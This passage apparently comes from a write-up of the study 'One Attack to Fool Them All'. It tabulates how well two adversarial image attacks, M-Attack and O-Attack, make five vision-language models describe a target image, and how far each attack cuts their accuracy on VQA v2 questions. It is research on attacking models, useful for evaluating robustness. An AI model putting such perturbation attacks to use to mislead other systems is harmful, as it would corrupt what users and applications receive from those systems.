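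*One Attack to Fool Them All* also tests questions that don't ask for a description. It uses 300 photographs from VQA v2, each with questions about the original picture. The table compares success on descriptions with accuracy on these questions for five of the six models tested.

| Model | Target described, M-Attack | Target described, O-Attack | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, M-Attack | Accuracy, O-Attack |
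|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 29.1% | 77.2% | 69.6% | 35.9% | 21.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42.8% | 81.6% | 45.2% | 16.1% | 7.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 38.2% | 80.9% | 67.6% | 42.3% | 22.3% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 40.9% | 83.2% | 78.8% | 36.7% | 20.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 49.5% | 79.7% | 57.5% | 22.2% | 10.3% |

The drop in accuracy is good evidence that the attack affects answers to many questions, because the optimisation used none of them, but it does not show that the new answers fit the target image. M-Attack made GPT-5.4 describe the target in only 29% of cases, yet cut its accuracy on questions by 48%. The two tests use different images, but the gap suggests that many wrong answers came from damage to the original content rather than from the model mistaking the image for the target.
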